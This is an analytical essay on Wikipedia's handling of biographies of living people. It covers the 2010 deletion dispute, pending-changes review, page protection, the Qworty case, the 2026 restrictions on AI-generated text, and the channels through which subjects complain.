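True claims can do harm too. If a true claim harms its subject by D, publishing it gains only B − D, and when D is larger than B, even certainty that the claim is true doesn't justify publishing it. Someone's home address is an example. The formula also combines readers' gains and the subject's losses as if they belonged to one person. With enough readers, mild amusement could outweigh a ruined career, and many people would reject that trade no matter how many readers were amused.

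Finally, the formula treats publication as a single decision, although editors can reverse it. If they remove a true claim and restore it a week later with a source, readers have missed it for a week. An employer who reads a false claim left up for that week may hire somebody else. This is probably the best argument for removing doubtful claims before discussing them, but it assumes that somebody will restore the true ones.

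### The deletions of January 2010

By January 2010, Wikipedia's editors had been removing contentious claims under the policy for four years, but about 50,000 biographies of living people were still listed as having no source. The policy was clear about unsourced accusations but much less clear about unsourced pages that looked harmless.

That month an administrator began deleting such pages, choosing ones that nobody had edited for at least six months and that no editor had on a watchlist (a list of pages whose changes an editor follows). Others joined in, including one who deleted biographies of living people (BLPs) that had lacked sources for at least three years. The Signpost's *BLP deletions cause uproar* (2010) reported that the first reactions were supportive, but strong opposition soon followed. One administrator blocked the person who had started the deletions, a second lifted the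 block, and a third reimposed it, then lifted it because the dispute had gone to the Arbitration Committee. An angry participant in Wikipedia's request for comment on unreferenced BLPs put the number of deleted articles at over 500, which would be about 1% of the backlog.

On 21 January Wales endorsed the deletions. He called biographies that had gone unsourced for several years "an easy and obvious first target", but admitted that he hadn't checked the individual deletions.

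Seventy-six people or groups submitted statements to the Arbitration Committee. It decided the matter the next day by motion, without a full case, and The Signpost recorded nine votes for and four against. *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 6* (2010) preserves the text of the motion. The committee pointed out that administrators had wide discretion and that its 2007 ruling had put the burden on people who wanted to keep disputed content. It added that unsourced biographies might contain "seemingly innocuous statements which are actually damaging", and that nobody could tell without finding sources.

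The committee called the deletions reasonable and commended the administrators who made them, but urged them to be "less chaotic". It reminded the administrators who had tried to stop the deletions that enforcing the policy came before "mere procedural concerns". It then declared an amnesty for everybody and recommended a central discussion.

The motion did little to calm the dispute. While editors were arguing over the wording of the deletion policy, an administrator edited the locked page and cited the motion as justification. Another administrator blocked the first for 24 hours for this, and the committee received a second case.

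### What the editors voted for

The central discussion drew 470 editors, who wrote more than 200,000 words. Participants posted proposals or statements, and others signed underneath. *Requests for comment/Biographies of living people/Archive 2* (2010) lists the counts, including these:

| Proposal or statement | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete every unsourced or poorly sourced biography on sight | 55 | 157 |
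| Give seven days' notice, then delete if nobody has added references | 163 | 35 |
| Give two days' notice | 64 | 48 |
| Give three months' notice, starting with the oldest (Wales's proposal) | 36 | 25 |
| The risk is too small to justify widespread deletion | 83 | 14 |
| Deleting old articles summarily is reckless | 66 | 6 |
| The real problem is unsourced contentious information | 48 | 15 |
| The committee's motion does not change deletion policy | 75 | 6 |

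People could sign as many statements as they liked, and some thought it improper to sign against anything, so opponents of one proposal might have signed a rival instead. The two sides later argued about whether to go by percentages or by numbers of supporters. Of the 72 people who took a side on the statement about old articles, 92% supported it, compared with 82% of 198 for the seven-day proposal. The rejection of deletion on sight is the easiest result to interpret, since 157 people signed against that proposal despite any reluctance to oppose things.

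Supporters of deletion on sight had some good arguments. They said that editors would never finish reading 50,000 articles one by one, and that if nobody had sourced a biography in years, nobody was likely to start now. They also argued that writing an article from sources is often quicker than finding sources for existing prose. One participant added that a missing article appears as a red link, which invites somebody to write it properly, whereas a bad article gives the impression that the work is done.

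Opponents replied that old articles were more likely to be right because readers had already had years to correct them. That argument is less convincing for the pages the administrators had picked, which were on nobody's watchlist.

The most useful contribution came from an editor who had tried to source 40 such articles that others had proposed for deletion. About ten were easy to source, about five were hard, and the editor gave up on roughly half as impossible or not worth the effort. Two of the easy ones, about an ambassador and a state legislator, took about a minute each. Just reading those two pages would have given anyone reason to think the subjects belonged in an encyclopedia.

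### Seven days to find a source

An arbitrator who had voted for the committee's motion summed up the first round on 7 February and found a "surprisingly clear consensus" for deletion after notice. A second round closed on 8 March. Phoebe, Bayer and seresin reported in *Financial statements, discussions, milestones* that it confirmed this approach and discouraged mass deletion, automated deletion of old articles and speedy deletion of new ones. The resulting rule covers only articles created after 18 March 2010, as an editor noted in *Proposed deletion of biographies of living people/Archive 4*.

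Under Wikipedia's policy on proposed deletion of biographies of living people, an editor may tag a biography for deletion only if it has no source for anything about the person, not even a bad source or a bare link at the bottom. Before tagging, the editor should check whether a vandal has removed the sources and should delete any unsourced contentious statements. The policy also encourages the editor to look for sources. If the page is wholly negative, the editor should request immediate deletion instead of waiting a week.

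The editor should then tell whoever created the article. Nobody may remove the tag until the article has a reliable source for at least one statement about the person. After seven days, an administrator other than the editor checks the page and its history and may delete the page or move it to a drafts area. If someone later provides a reliable source, an administrator can restore the article.

The test for adding the tag is deliberately different from the test for removing it, so editors have to argue about reliability only when somebody adds a source during the seven days. If they could tag an article for having unreliable sources, they would have that argument on thousands of pages.

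But one reliable source for one statement is very little to require. A footnote for the novelist's birthplace would save her biography even if every other sentence in it were unsourced. Editors would still have to remove any contentious claims among them, but only after somebody noticed those claims.

The compromise rule also did nothing about the 50,000 articles that had started the argument, and set no deadline for them. Under Wales's plan, those unsourced for more than three years would have been deleted on 1 May.

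### What happened to the backlog

Volunteers cleared most of the backlog of unsourced biographies anyway. By 7 February the number had already fallen by more than 10%. Editors working on Australian topics cut their share from 1,652 in December to under 600 by 20 February, and one of them thought only ten to twenty people had been involved.

A small team then worked through the old articles one month's tags at a time. *Unreferenced BLP Rescue/Archive 2* (2010), the archive of the team's talk page, includes a count from 8 December 2010. The list then held 5,443 biographies tagged since April and 13,841 from the original backlog, which had shrunk by roughly 36,000 in less than eleven months.

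That count doesn't separate the articles that editors sourced from those they deleted. Some should never have been on the list, because they already had sources or because their subjects were dead. The September 2008 group started with 183 articles. When the team finished it, 12 articles, or about one in fifteen, were waiting for deletion, and others may already have been deleted. The editor who tried 40 articles in January had given up on about half, but somebody had already picked those out for deletion. Most of the 36,000 articles probably survived, though these two samples are too small and too different to give a percentage.

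The work was tedious. The volunteers were clearing about 30 articles a day that autumn, and the team got stuck on a batch of Thai footballers, whose names can be spelled dozens of ways in the Latin alphabet. An editor who could read Thai spent five hours on 18 of them and then doubted it had been worth it. Others were losing patience with the approach. Around the start of December, someone began blanking old unsourced biographies, and another editor restored most of them.

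### Were missing footnotes the right thing to look for?

Many opponents of the deletions thought the administrators were targeting the wrong articles. One argued in Wikipedia's request for comment on unreferenced biographies of living people that the policy exists to remove damaging claims, and that the great majority of unsourced biographies contain none. This editor had seen no evidence that such pages caused many complaints, and said that the biographies that upset their subjects usually did have sources.

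The rescue team's experience supports this. In October 2010, after clearing several months' worth of articles, its members wondered how many libels and attack pages they had found. One remembered a single case and thought a colleague had found two. Another had mostly found exaggerated praise, probably written by the subjects. These are the recollections of people who wanted to save articles, and other editors may have deleted the worst pages before the team got to them. Still, if libel had been common in the backlog, the team would surely have noticed.

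A biography with footnotes can also be bad. On 2 March 2010 Wikipedia's main page featured a fake biography for six hours. A writer for a blog about Wikipedia had planted it as a test, and it got through the review for that part of the page. *New Georgia Encyclopedia, BLPs, Ombudsmen, and more* (Phoebe, seresin and colleagues, 2010) reported that the same blog had surveyed the subjects of 26 randomly chosen biographies. Fifteen replied, and four of them considered their articles significantly inaccurate or unfair. The sample is tiny and these people were judging their own biographies, but the result suggests that the problem went well beyond pages without sources. The summary of the first round of the request for comment contains the same view.

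The Arbitration Committee answered that a harmful statement may look harmless. For example, a sentence saying that a man served in a certain regiment seems innocent unless you know that the regiment carried out a massacre. A volunteer who found a source for the man's date of birth and moved on would miss the harm. The opponent quoted above called this danger theoretical and asked for evidence that it was a significant problem. The rescue team's experience can't show whether it was, because its members would have overlooked such statements.

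A better defence of looking for missing footnotes is that people can agree on whether a page has any. Wikipedia's editors found it much harder to agree on what was "contentious", and in early 2010 they had to open a separate request for comment to clarify that word in the policy. The volunteer who corrected only the spelling in Seigenthaler's false biography might have reacted differently to a rule that only required pages to have a source.

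So the opponents were largely right about the danger. A missing footnote is weak evidence that a biography is libellous, though it is much better evidence that nobody has been maintaining the page. That is a good reason to have somebody read the article before deciding whether to delete it.

### What editors lose when they remove true claims

Years later, editors were still arguing about people who delete unsourced statements that nobody disputes. In *Verifiability/Archive 77*, an archive of the verifiability policy's talk page, one editor complained about another who did this constantly and answered every objection by citing the burden of evidence. The critic had found a source for one of the deleted passages in under two minutes. The critic argued that once the text is gone, nobody can come along and think, "Oh, I know where to find that."

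Anyone who thinks to look can still find a deleted sentence in the page's history, but once an administrator deletes a whole page, only administrators can read it. The editor who checked the 40 articles called the promise to restore pages on request "ludicrous", because most people couldn't see what they would be asking for.

Another participant thought that people who write unsourced biographies were mostly newcomers who hadn't read the rules, might not look at Wikipedia again within a week and wouldn't understand the tag. Somebody else would then have to save the article or watch it disappear, which the participant compared to a hostage situation. A supporter of the seven-day rule replied that people who have just created an article tend to come back within hours or days to see what has happened to it. If that's right, a week is long enough for most of them, and it helps that the rule applies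 only to new articles.

A rule that removes whatever editors can't source will also, in practice, remove more about people whose newspapers are not in English or not online. The rescue team had special difficulty with African politicians and Thai footballers, about whom there was little in English online. One member proposed deleting an article about a man described as a minister of justice, because no source turned up. A colleague objected, and a third agreed that a subject who might be so important deserved a proper discussion, which an American or British minister would hardly have needed.

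Strict demands for sources can also lead people to fake compliance. An experienced editor warned in 2010 that people would invent references, cite foreign books that nobody could check, or put one footnote at the end of a paragraph when it supported only the last few words.

The same editor accused administrators of applying the policy selectively, deleting criticism that a newspaper supported while restoring unsourced accusations against politicians on the other side. The policy warns against slanting a biography in its subject's favour by removing legitimate material, but its procedure helps anyone who wants to do so. An editor can delete a well-sourced scandal from a politician's biography and say that the policy requires it. As long as the objection seems sincere, everyone else has to reach agreement before restoring the same text.

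## Reviewing edits before readers see them, and penalties for editors

An editor can remove a false accusation only after somebody has published it, and by then people may have read it. Some language editions of Wikipedia therefore hold back newcomers' edits until a volunteer has looked at them. German Wikipedia does this on nearly all its articles. English Wikipedia considered doing it for every article about a living person but chose to do it only on selected pages.

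### Who has to wait

The software behind this, Flagged Revisions, lets each language edition set its own rules. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which people without accounts always count as untrusted and people with new accounts do until they have edited enough. German Wikipedia requires at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

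A trusted editor's change appears at once, while one from an untrusted editor goes into a queue. Readers keep seeing the last approved version until a volunteer with reviewing rights handles the queued change. The reviewer can approve it, undo it, or fix and publish it. The software doesn't notify the author of the outcome.

English Wikipedia's version, pending changes, works only on pages where an administrator has switched it on. Suppose it is on for our novelist's biography, and somebody without an account adds that she plagiarised her first book. Logged-in users see the new sentence immediately, but everyone else sees the biography without it. If an established editor then corrects a date on the same page, the correction has to wait too, because it builds on a version nobody has checked.

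Under Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes, reviewers should refuse edits that contain vandalism, libel, personal attacks or obvious copyright violations, or that conflict with the living-persons policy. That includes the unsourced accusation of plagiarism. But the check is quick, and reviewers don't need to know anything about the subject or vouch for the edits they accept. If an edit changes a fact without giving a source, the reviewer may look for one, but can accept the edit without one if nothing suggests vandalism. A mild falsehood with a plausible footnote would probably get through.

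### Why English Wikipedia reviews so few pages

In January 2009 vandals changed the articles about two US senators, Edward Kennedy and Robert Byrd, to say falsely that they had died. Jimmy Wales urged English Wikipedia to adopt Flagged Revisions, and 80% of participants in a poll agreed. That August, news organisations reported that edits to articles about living people would soon need approval.

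That plan never took effect. Instead, a two-month trial of pending changes began on 14 June 2010 and covered 1,409 pages. Editors then voted on whether to keep the feature, and one option was to extend it to all biographies of living people. In total, 407 favoured using it in some form and 217 were against.

The feature stayed on after the trial's agreed end date, which angered people who had accepted only a trial. In February 2011 an administrator, Beeblebrox, opened a new discussion to settle whether Wikipedia should use pending changes at all. It ended after 101 days, with editors switching the feature off but leaving the question unsettled. Beeblebrox blamed participants who had insisted on turning it off before discussing anything else (*The pending changes fiasco*, 2011). One of them replied that editors had twice agreed on an end date and that the people running the trial had ignored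 both dates.

A year later, *The future of pending changes* (Whenaxis, 2012) reported on another discussion, in which the arguments about the feature itself were clearer. One opponent thought everyone should be able to edit equally and feared that reviewers would reject valid edits they disagreed with. Supporters said the feature stopped bad edits while still allowing good ones. Others liked the idea but worried about a huge backlog. By mid-April, 202 people supported using the feature under a draft policy, 77 wanted to abandon it and 9 wanted a better policy first.

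English Wikipedia brought pending changes back on 1 December 2012. According to Wikipedia's page on pending changes, relatively few articles use it. Administrators apply it mainly to rarely edited pages that new users have repeatedly vandalised or where they have repeatedly added claims that break the living-persons policy. Like semi-protection, it therefore helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

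The backlog that some editors feared hasn't appeared on these few pages. On 19 February 2026 the review queue was empty, and 9,023 accounts had the right to review. That doesn't show that the same volunteers could review edits to more than a million biographies.

### What happened when Wikipedias reviewed edits first

Tran and colleagues studied 17 language editions, including the German, Russian, Polish and Arabic ones, for the 12 months before and after each adopted Flagged Revisions. They counted an edit as bad if another editor later reverted it. After the change, the number of bad edits by unregistered users that reached readers fell by 1.78 standard deviations, which is very large compared with the usual month-to-month variation. For all editors, it fell by 1.27 standard deviations.

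Some of that drop was almost guaranteed, since the software hides these edits until somebody has reviewed them. The result is good evidence that reviewers stop edits that other editors would have removed anyway. It can't show how many false statements reviewers approve, because the measure doesn't count those that nobody later reverted.

The study is more informative about side effects, which people disagreed about. Some expected newcomers to give up if their work didn't appear at once, and others hoped that people would edit more carefully if they knew somebody would check. Neither effect was large. The share of edits that others reverted didn't measurably change. The researchers also looked at 1,972,861 newcomers who first edited within 90 days of the change. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never became public, the estimated share who came back within 60 days was 67% before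 the change and only 2% lower afterwards.

Unregistered users seemed to edit less, with their monthly edits falling by about 0.63 standard deviations. The paper treats this drop as not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but its reported p-value of 0.003 is below its own corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the drop is worth taking seriously.

Hungarian Wikipedia made the opposite change on 9 April 2018, when it began showing readers the latest version of every article while volunteers continued to review edits afterwards. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyze effect of huwiki FlaggedRevs configuration change on problematic edits*, unregistered users then made about 33% more edits. Each month there were roughly 2,000 more useful edits, 500 more acts of vandalism and 800 more well-meant edits that needed fixing. These estimates came from a program that scores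 edits. The share of unregistered edits that were probably damaging rose only from about 32% to 35%, and newcomers were no more likely to stay.

A participant noticed that the number of unregistered editors was already growing before the change, so it may not explain the whole increase. Still, the Hungarian figures fit the drop that Tran and colleagues found. Hungarian Wikipedia went back to hiding unreviewed edits on 10 December 2020, according to a later page on Wikimedia Phabricator.

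The English trial suggests that the benefits vary a lot from page to page. Resident Mario and Bayer (2010), in *Pending changes poll, Public policy classes, Payment schemes debate, and more*, reported that 84% of the trial pages averaged less than one edit a day from unregistered users. On the most heavily edited pages, editors reverted more than half of the edits from unregistered users, and on one politician's biography they reverted 88%.

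### Is it better to check first or correct later?

Correcting edits after publication works well for crude vandalism on pages that people watch. In one preliminary count, editors reverted most vandalism within about five minutes on average, and unregistered users had committed about 90% of it. But such a count includes only the vandalism that somebody recognised, so it omits plausible false sentences that remain on the page unnoticed.

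The main drawback of reviewing edits before readers see them is delay, which varies widely. Tran and colleagues found that the median wait for edits by people without accounts was more than two hours on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422.

If reviews take two hours, checking edits before readers see them is clearly better for biographies of living people, for the same reason that editors remove doubtful claims before discussing them. If reviews take 13 days, the case is much weaker, because corrections have to wait too. People who find a false accusation in their own biography have usually never edited Wikipedia before, so if one of them deletes it, most readers will still see it until a reviewer approves the deletion.

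A Wikipedia edition shouldn't hold edits to every biography for review unless it has enough volunteers to clear the queue within hours. By April 2017, only 24 editions had adopted Flagged Revisions, the software for this kind of review. The Wikimedia Foundation then stopped letting others adopt it, citing technical problems and the staff time it required.

### Page protection, blocks and contentious topics

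When edits to a page keep causing trouble, an administrator can limit who may edit it. Wikipedia's protection policy includes these levels:

| Setting | New and unregistered editors | Established editors | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pending changes | Can edit, but most readers see the change only after review | Can edit normally unless an earlier change is waiting | Quiet pages with repeated vandalism or living-persons violations |
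| Semi-protection | Cannot edit | Can edit normally | Pages that new users keep vandalising |
| Extended confirmed protection | Cannot edit | Can edit if they have a longer record | Contentious topics, or pages where semi-protection has failed |
| Full protection | Cannot edit | Cannot edit unless they are administrators | Edit wars |

Protecting a page stops everybody below a certain access level from editing it freely, including people who have done nothing wrong. A block stops one account or IP address from editing. Blocks work best against people who value their accounts, which a passing vandal usually doesn't.

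Administrators have extra powers over material about living people. In June 2008 the Arbitration Committee authorised them to use "any and all means at their disposal" to make articles comply with the living-persons policy. If an editor ignored a warning, an administrator could ban them from all biographies of living people or block them for up to a year. The Signpost's *ArbCom's BLP "special enforcement" remedy proves controversial* (2008) reported that many editors thought the committee was in effect making policy. One defender replied that the committee was mostly restating existing rules and had added safeguards, such as warnings and a central log.

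Biographical material about living and recently dead people is now a "contentious topic", an area where the committee gives administrators more authority because of persistent disruption by editors. This authority covers whole biographies and relevant passages on other pages. An administrator who isn't involved in the dispute can act alone to protect a page, restrict what a particular editor may do, or limit how often people may undo each other's changes. They can also require editors whose changes have been undone to get agreement before making them again.

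The editor must normally have known about the topic's special status, so newcomers get an alert first. A restricted editor can appeal to the administrator who imposed the restriction, then to other administrators or editors, and then to the committee. Another administrator who lifts a restriction without following the procedure risks losing administrator rights. After a year, however, any administrator can lift a restriction that a colleague imposed alone.

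On ordinary pages, one administrator can usually reverse another's decision, so a well-connected editor may only need to find a sympathetic administrator. The procedure makes that harder, but it also makes a mistaken restriction harder to undo, which makes the appeals important.

### What Qworty got away with

On 27 January 2013, an editor called Qworty made 14 changes to the article about the late Southern novelist Barry Hannah. According to Salon's *Revenge, ego and the corruption of Wikipedia* (2013), Qworty removed quotations from Hannah's work, a list of his literary prizes, and 20 links to interviews, obituaries and reminiscences. Mic's *Revenge is Best Served On Wikipedia* reported that he also changed the cause of death to a more embarrassing one.

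Qworty was Robert Clark Young, a novelist whose work had been poorly received at a workshop Hannah ran. According to Bernstein (2013), in *Wikipedia*, Young had spent at least eight years secretly using Wikipedia to improve his reputation and take revenge on rivals. Salon reported that he also played a leading part in getting another author's biography deleted. He ridiculed that author as a self-appointed messiah and accused him of repeatedly editing his own page.

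Pending changes wouldn't have stopped Qworty, because the software publishes established editors' changes automatically. Checking his edits one at a time might not have helped much either, because editors often cut links and long quotations for good reasons, and deletion debates are the normal way to decide whether someone should have an article. His motive became clear only to people who compared his work on many articles and knew who he was.

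Wikipedia's rule against "outing", or revealing an editor's identity, made that difficult. The people who exposed Young belonged to Wikipediocracy, a website critical of Wikipedia. Salon noted that Young had admitted his identity on his Wikipedia user page. Otherwise, editors could have been blocked just for linking to the article that named him.

Volunteers who write about dangerous people or governments have good reason to stay anonymous. But anonymity puts the subjects of biographies at a disadvantage, because an editor they can't identify can write about them for years without disclosing a grudge. An administrator could use the contentious-topic powers to ban such an editor from biographies, but only after someone noticed the pattern.

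### Restrictions on AI-written text

A reviewer can recognise an obscene joke in seconds, but text from a language model takes much longer to check. It usually reads well, so somebody has to open the cited sources to find out whether they exist and support it. A fabricated claim about a living person could easily pass the quick check that pending changes provides.

In October 2025, Bri, Soni and HaeB reported in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* that the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days. Some of that growth may have come from administrators blocking people more readily. Readers asked which policy justified the blocks. One suggested a rule on deleting AI-generated pages, but thought no policy authorised blocking people for using a model. Another suggested the general rules against disruptive editing.

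English Wikipedia's guideline on AI text at first only banned generating new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors extended the ban to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reported overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

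404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the new rule's rationale that AI-generated text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". It also quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in June Jimmy Wales thought newer models fabricated less but that the problem was still "very, very bad".

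German Wikipedia had adopted a broader ban a month earlier. Its editors voted 208 to 108 to prohibit text that a language model had written or edited, even on discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently. In May, Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a rule closer to the English one, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Editors there may use a model to proofread their own text, or to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

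Under these bans, editors don't have to prove that each generated sentence is wrong. Like the 2010 rule on biographies without any source, the bans let editors act on a simpler question than whether the text is true. But a missing source is easy to see, and nobody can be sure from reading a paragraph that a model wrote it. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), a volunteer who helps clean up AI text said that methods of detecting it were still changing. An editor who uses a model carefully and admits it is easier to catch than one who pastes in unchecked text and denies it.

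## How people complain about what Wikipedia says of them

Reviewers and administrators can deal only with false statements that somebody notices. The subject of an article is the person most likely to recognise one, but many subjects don't know that their article exists. When a blog about Wikipedia surveyed the subjects of 26 biographies in 2010, only eight of the 15 who replied had known about their articles, according to Phoebe and colleagues. Four had serious complaints, five thought their article mostly or entirely fair and accurate, and six thought it somewhat so. Most of the 15 asked the bloggers for help correcting something. They had rated their familiarity with Wikipedia highly, but the bloggers found them "clueless" about how it works and whom to tell about errors.

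Even if the 15 subjects who replied were a random sample, the true share of subjects with serious complaints could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. The sample may not have been random, since people with a grievance are probably more likely to reply. If the eleven who didn't reply had no serious complaints, the share would be 15% of everyone asked. The finding that subjects don't know whom to ask is easier to believe, because Wikipedia has several complaint routes, run by different people with different powers.

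Suppose our novelist looks herself up and reads that she plagiarised parts of her first book. The newspaper article cited in the footnote reported only that two critics had accused her of it. The biography also gives her home address.

### Changing the article herself

Her quickest option is to click "edit" and delete the sentence. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy discourages people from writing about themselves, but lets them fix obvious errors and remove poorly sourced statements. Whoever next looks at the page decides whether her deletion stands, and should follow the sourcing rules. It should stand, because the newspaper doesn't support the sentence. But an editor may see only that someone without an account has removed a sentence with a footnote, which vandals also do.

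The policy therefore has a leniency rule. When a logged-out editor blanks all or part of a living person's biography, other editors should consider that this may be the subject, avoid treating the edit as vandalism and invite the person to explain. The rule goes back to a principle called "Mercy", which the Arbitration Committee passed 6–0, with one abstention, in December 2005. The arbitrators thought that people who find false or very negative claims about themselves are easily drawn into undignified behaviour, and that editors should treat this as a newcomer's mistake. Qworty, who used Wikipedia against literary rivals, did the opposite when he ridiculed an author who had supposedly edited his own page.

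Editors are lenient with her, but that doesn't give her control of the text. If she replaces the accusation with praise from her publisher, they will remove the praise. They would also restore the accusation if the newspaper had supported it. She may learn the result only by looking at the page again, since editors often explain their changes in a one-line note in the page's history, where a newcomer wouldn't think to look.

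### The talk page and the noticeboard

If another editor undoes her deletion, or she would rather not edit the article, she can point out the mistake on its talk page. Editors who watch the page discuss whether to change the sentence, and again decide by whether the source supports it. If somebody answers, she gets written reasons and can dispute them.

Svensson Glad (2026), one of the volunteers who answer Wikipedia's email, writes in *The inbox behind Wikipedia* that there are often too few editors watching for that to happen. A biography of a moderately successful novelist is the sort of page that few people watch.

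She can then post on the biographies of living persons noticeboard and ask uninvolved editors to look at the article. These editors have no more authority over the text than the people on the talk page, but they didn't write the biography, so they have less reason to defend it. An administrator who reads the complaint can also lock the page if the case is clear.

Both places are public, which Svensson Glad thinks discourages people from complaining. To complain that her biography calls her a plagiarist, the novelist has to connect her name with plagiarism on another page. She also has to do it under her own name, while the people who answer her mostly use pseudonyms. The policy advises subjects that demanding behaviour, "even if entirely understandable", often works less well on volunteers. That's realistic, but someone who has just read a false accusation against herself will probably find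 it hard to stay polite.

### Emailing the volunteer response team

Email is private and, for many people, the obvious way to complain. The volunteer response team asks for a link to the article and a description of the problem. It also handles copyright permissions and confirms that an editor who uses a well-known person's name is that person.

The team has no editorial power. Its replies come from a Wikipedia address and look official, but each carries a disclaimer that it isn't official correspondence from the Wikimedia Foundation. The volunteer who reads the novelist's email can correct the sentence only as any other editor can, and other editors can undo the correction. Much of the team's work is explaining why an article is worded as it is and telling people to use the talk page. Svensson Glad reports that many never go there, and instead keep emailing and expect a personal explanation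 of why some sources are acceptable and others aren't, or why Wikipedia can't simply make the change they want.

Confidentiality can also hinder a complaint. Suppose the novelist sends a private letter in which her publisher clears her of copying. The volunteer isn't allowed to show it to the editors arguing about the sentence, and they couldn't cite an unpublished letter anyway.

The team answers hundreds of emails a week in the English-language inboxes alone. There seem to be no published figures for how long people wait for a reply or how often an article changes as a result. Svensson Glad writes that senders are very rarely satisfied, but that many of them mainly want to vent, and that a noticeable number of the emails in 2025 concerned Wikipedia's coverage of Gaza and Zionism. So we can't infer from their dissatisfaction how many subjects had a good case. Privacy requests from subjects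 increased over the previous year.

It's also unclear who checks the team's work. Eight administrators choose its members by unpublished criteria and mostly choose their own successors. In the comments under the article, an editor named Andy Mabbett complained that he had spent six years asking who oversees the team. Svensson Glad acknowledged that nobody reviews replies systematically and that no outside body routinely supervises ordinary cases, although a separate commission can investigate privacy breaches. If the novelist gets a bad answer, she can complain to the team's administrators, or write again and hope that a different volunteer answers.

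### Philip Roth and *The Human Stain*

In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's article about his novel *The Human Stain*. The article mentioned a suggestion that the writer Anatole Broyard had inspired the main character, a professor who hides that he is black. Roth said this was wrong and that the book grew out of something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist. An administrator told the person who had contacted Wikipedia for Roth that an author is the greatest authority on his own work, "but we require secondary sources". In September Roth told the story in an open letter in The New Yorker. Wikipedia editors then added his account to the article and cited the letter.

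Many people found it ridiculous that Wikipedia wouldn't take a novelist's word about his own novel. The administrator had a point, but explained it badly. The policy lets editors rely on what people publish about themselves, so they didn't need a critic or journalist to confirm where Roth got his idea. But he had to have published his account somewhere, because readers can't check a private message. A short statement on his website might have been enough, although editors could have objected to the parts about Broyard and Tumin, since people's self-published statements don't count as sources on anybody else.

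Roth also wanted the suggestion about Broyard removed, but his case for that was weaker. Several reviewers had made the comparison when the novel came out. Roth knew better than they did what had inspired him, but an article about the book can report both his account and the reviewers' comparison.

Very few people can get an open letter into The New Yorker. Almost everyone else could put a statement on a website, but somebody at Wikipedia would need to tell them that this would help.

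### Hiding old versions of a page

After somebody corrects the novelist's biography, the accusation and her address remain in the page's history, where anyone can read them. That happened to John Seigenthaler too. The novelist can ask the oversight team to hide the old versions. This small group of trusted volunteers can hide a version even from administrators, and considers requests about personal information and potentially libellous statements.

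Removing the address should be an easy decision. Any editor can take it out of the current article. The policy recommends giving the change only a bland note and keeping the request to the oversight team quiet, because an announcement would lead curious readers to the old version.

The accusation is harder to judge. Calling her a plagiarist went further than the newspaper did and may be libellous, but the critics' accusation is already public, so the team might think the ordinary correction was enough. It makes these decisions in private. If it agrees with her, she can see in the page's history that the old version is no longer readable. She will still have to deal separately with any other website that copied it.

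### When a subject asks for deletion

The novelist may not want an article at all. Editors will usually discuss in public whether to delete it, focusing mostly on whether independent sources have written enough about her. An administrator then judges whether they agreed. If they didn't, Wikipedia normally keeps the article.

If a "relatively unknown, non-public" figure has asked for their article to be deleted and the discussion ends without a rough consensus, the administrator may delete it. The request doesn't affect the outcome if most participants have good reasons to keep the article or if they agree to delete it.

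The policy doesn't define "relatively unknown", and administrators decide whether to delete a biography even when the subject qualifies. A first novelist with two short reviews might get her page deleted, while one who has won major prizes almost certainly wouldn't. Administrators may also delete a poorly sourced biography of an unknown person if nobody in the discussion objects, whether or not the subject has asked. They can then stop people from recreating the page, and can blank the discussion, since it might still embarrass the subject.

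Subjects have similar influence over whether an article gives their full date of birth. If the novelist complains about hers, editors should normally cut it to the year, even if reliable sources have published it in full. Readers lose very little in either case, only a day and a month or an article that editors couldn't agree was worth having. Her objection doesn't carry that weight against a well-documented accusation, which could matter a good deal to readers.

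### What the Wikimedia Foundation does with requests

Someone who isn't satisfied with the response from Wikipedia's volunteers can write to the Wikimedia Foundation. Its staff consider whether the law requires a change and whether the text complies with Wikipedia's policies. If they find no problem, they don't change the volunteers' decision.

Jacob Rogers, who leads the Wikimedia Foundation's work on such complaints, told Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that they typically come from people accused of serious crimes or scams, or described as "far-right" or "far-left". Section 230 lets Wikimedia tell Americans to persuade the editors instead. Without it, Rogers said, even baseless claims would be expensive, because it is hard to make a single filing in an American court for less than $20,000.

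The Foundation started publishing figures in 2014. It granted none of the 304 general requests to alter or remove content that it received from July 2012 to June 2014, Time reported. It also granted none of the 234 it received in the first half of 2015, according to a Foundation post in The Signpost, or of the 343 in the second half of 2017, according to Techdirt's *Wikimedia's Transparency Report* (2018). In 2024 it granted four out of 664, Mullin reported. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported receiving 532 requests from July to December 2025. It gave the outcome of its copyright requests but not how many of these 532 it had granted.

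The Foundation granted four of 664 requests, or 0.6%, but that figure leaves out everything that volunteers handle, and volunteers make nearly all the corrections. If the Foundation sends the novelist to the talk page and an editor there fixes the sentence, she gets what she wanted, but the Foundation presumably doesn't count her request as granted. The volunteer response team also gets far more mail than the Foundation. Even at 200 English-language replies a week, it would send 5,200 in six months, about ten times the number of requests the Foundation received in late 2025. Many of those emails have nothing to do with biographies, though, so nobody can work out from either number how often subjects succeed.

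The Wikimedia Foundation's totals also mix different kinds of requests. According to the Foundation, the 314 it received in the second half of 2024 included 113 about English Wikipedia, 35 about the media library Wikimedia Commons, and ten about sites it doesn't run. Governments and politicians sent 37, including 17 from a Russian federal agency. The three requests the Foundation granted concerned the English, French and Hebrew Wikipedias.

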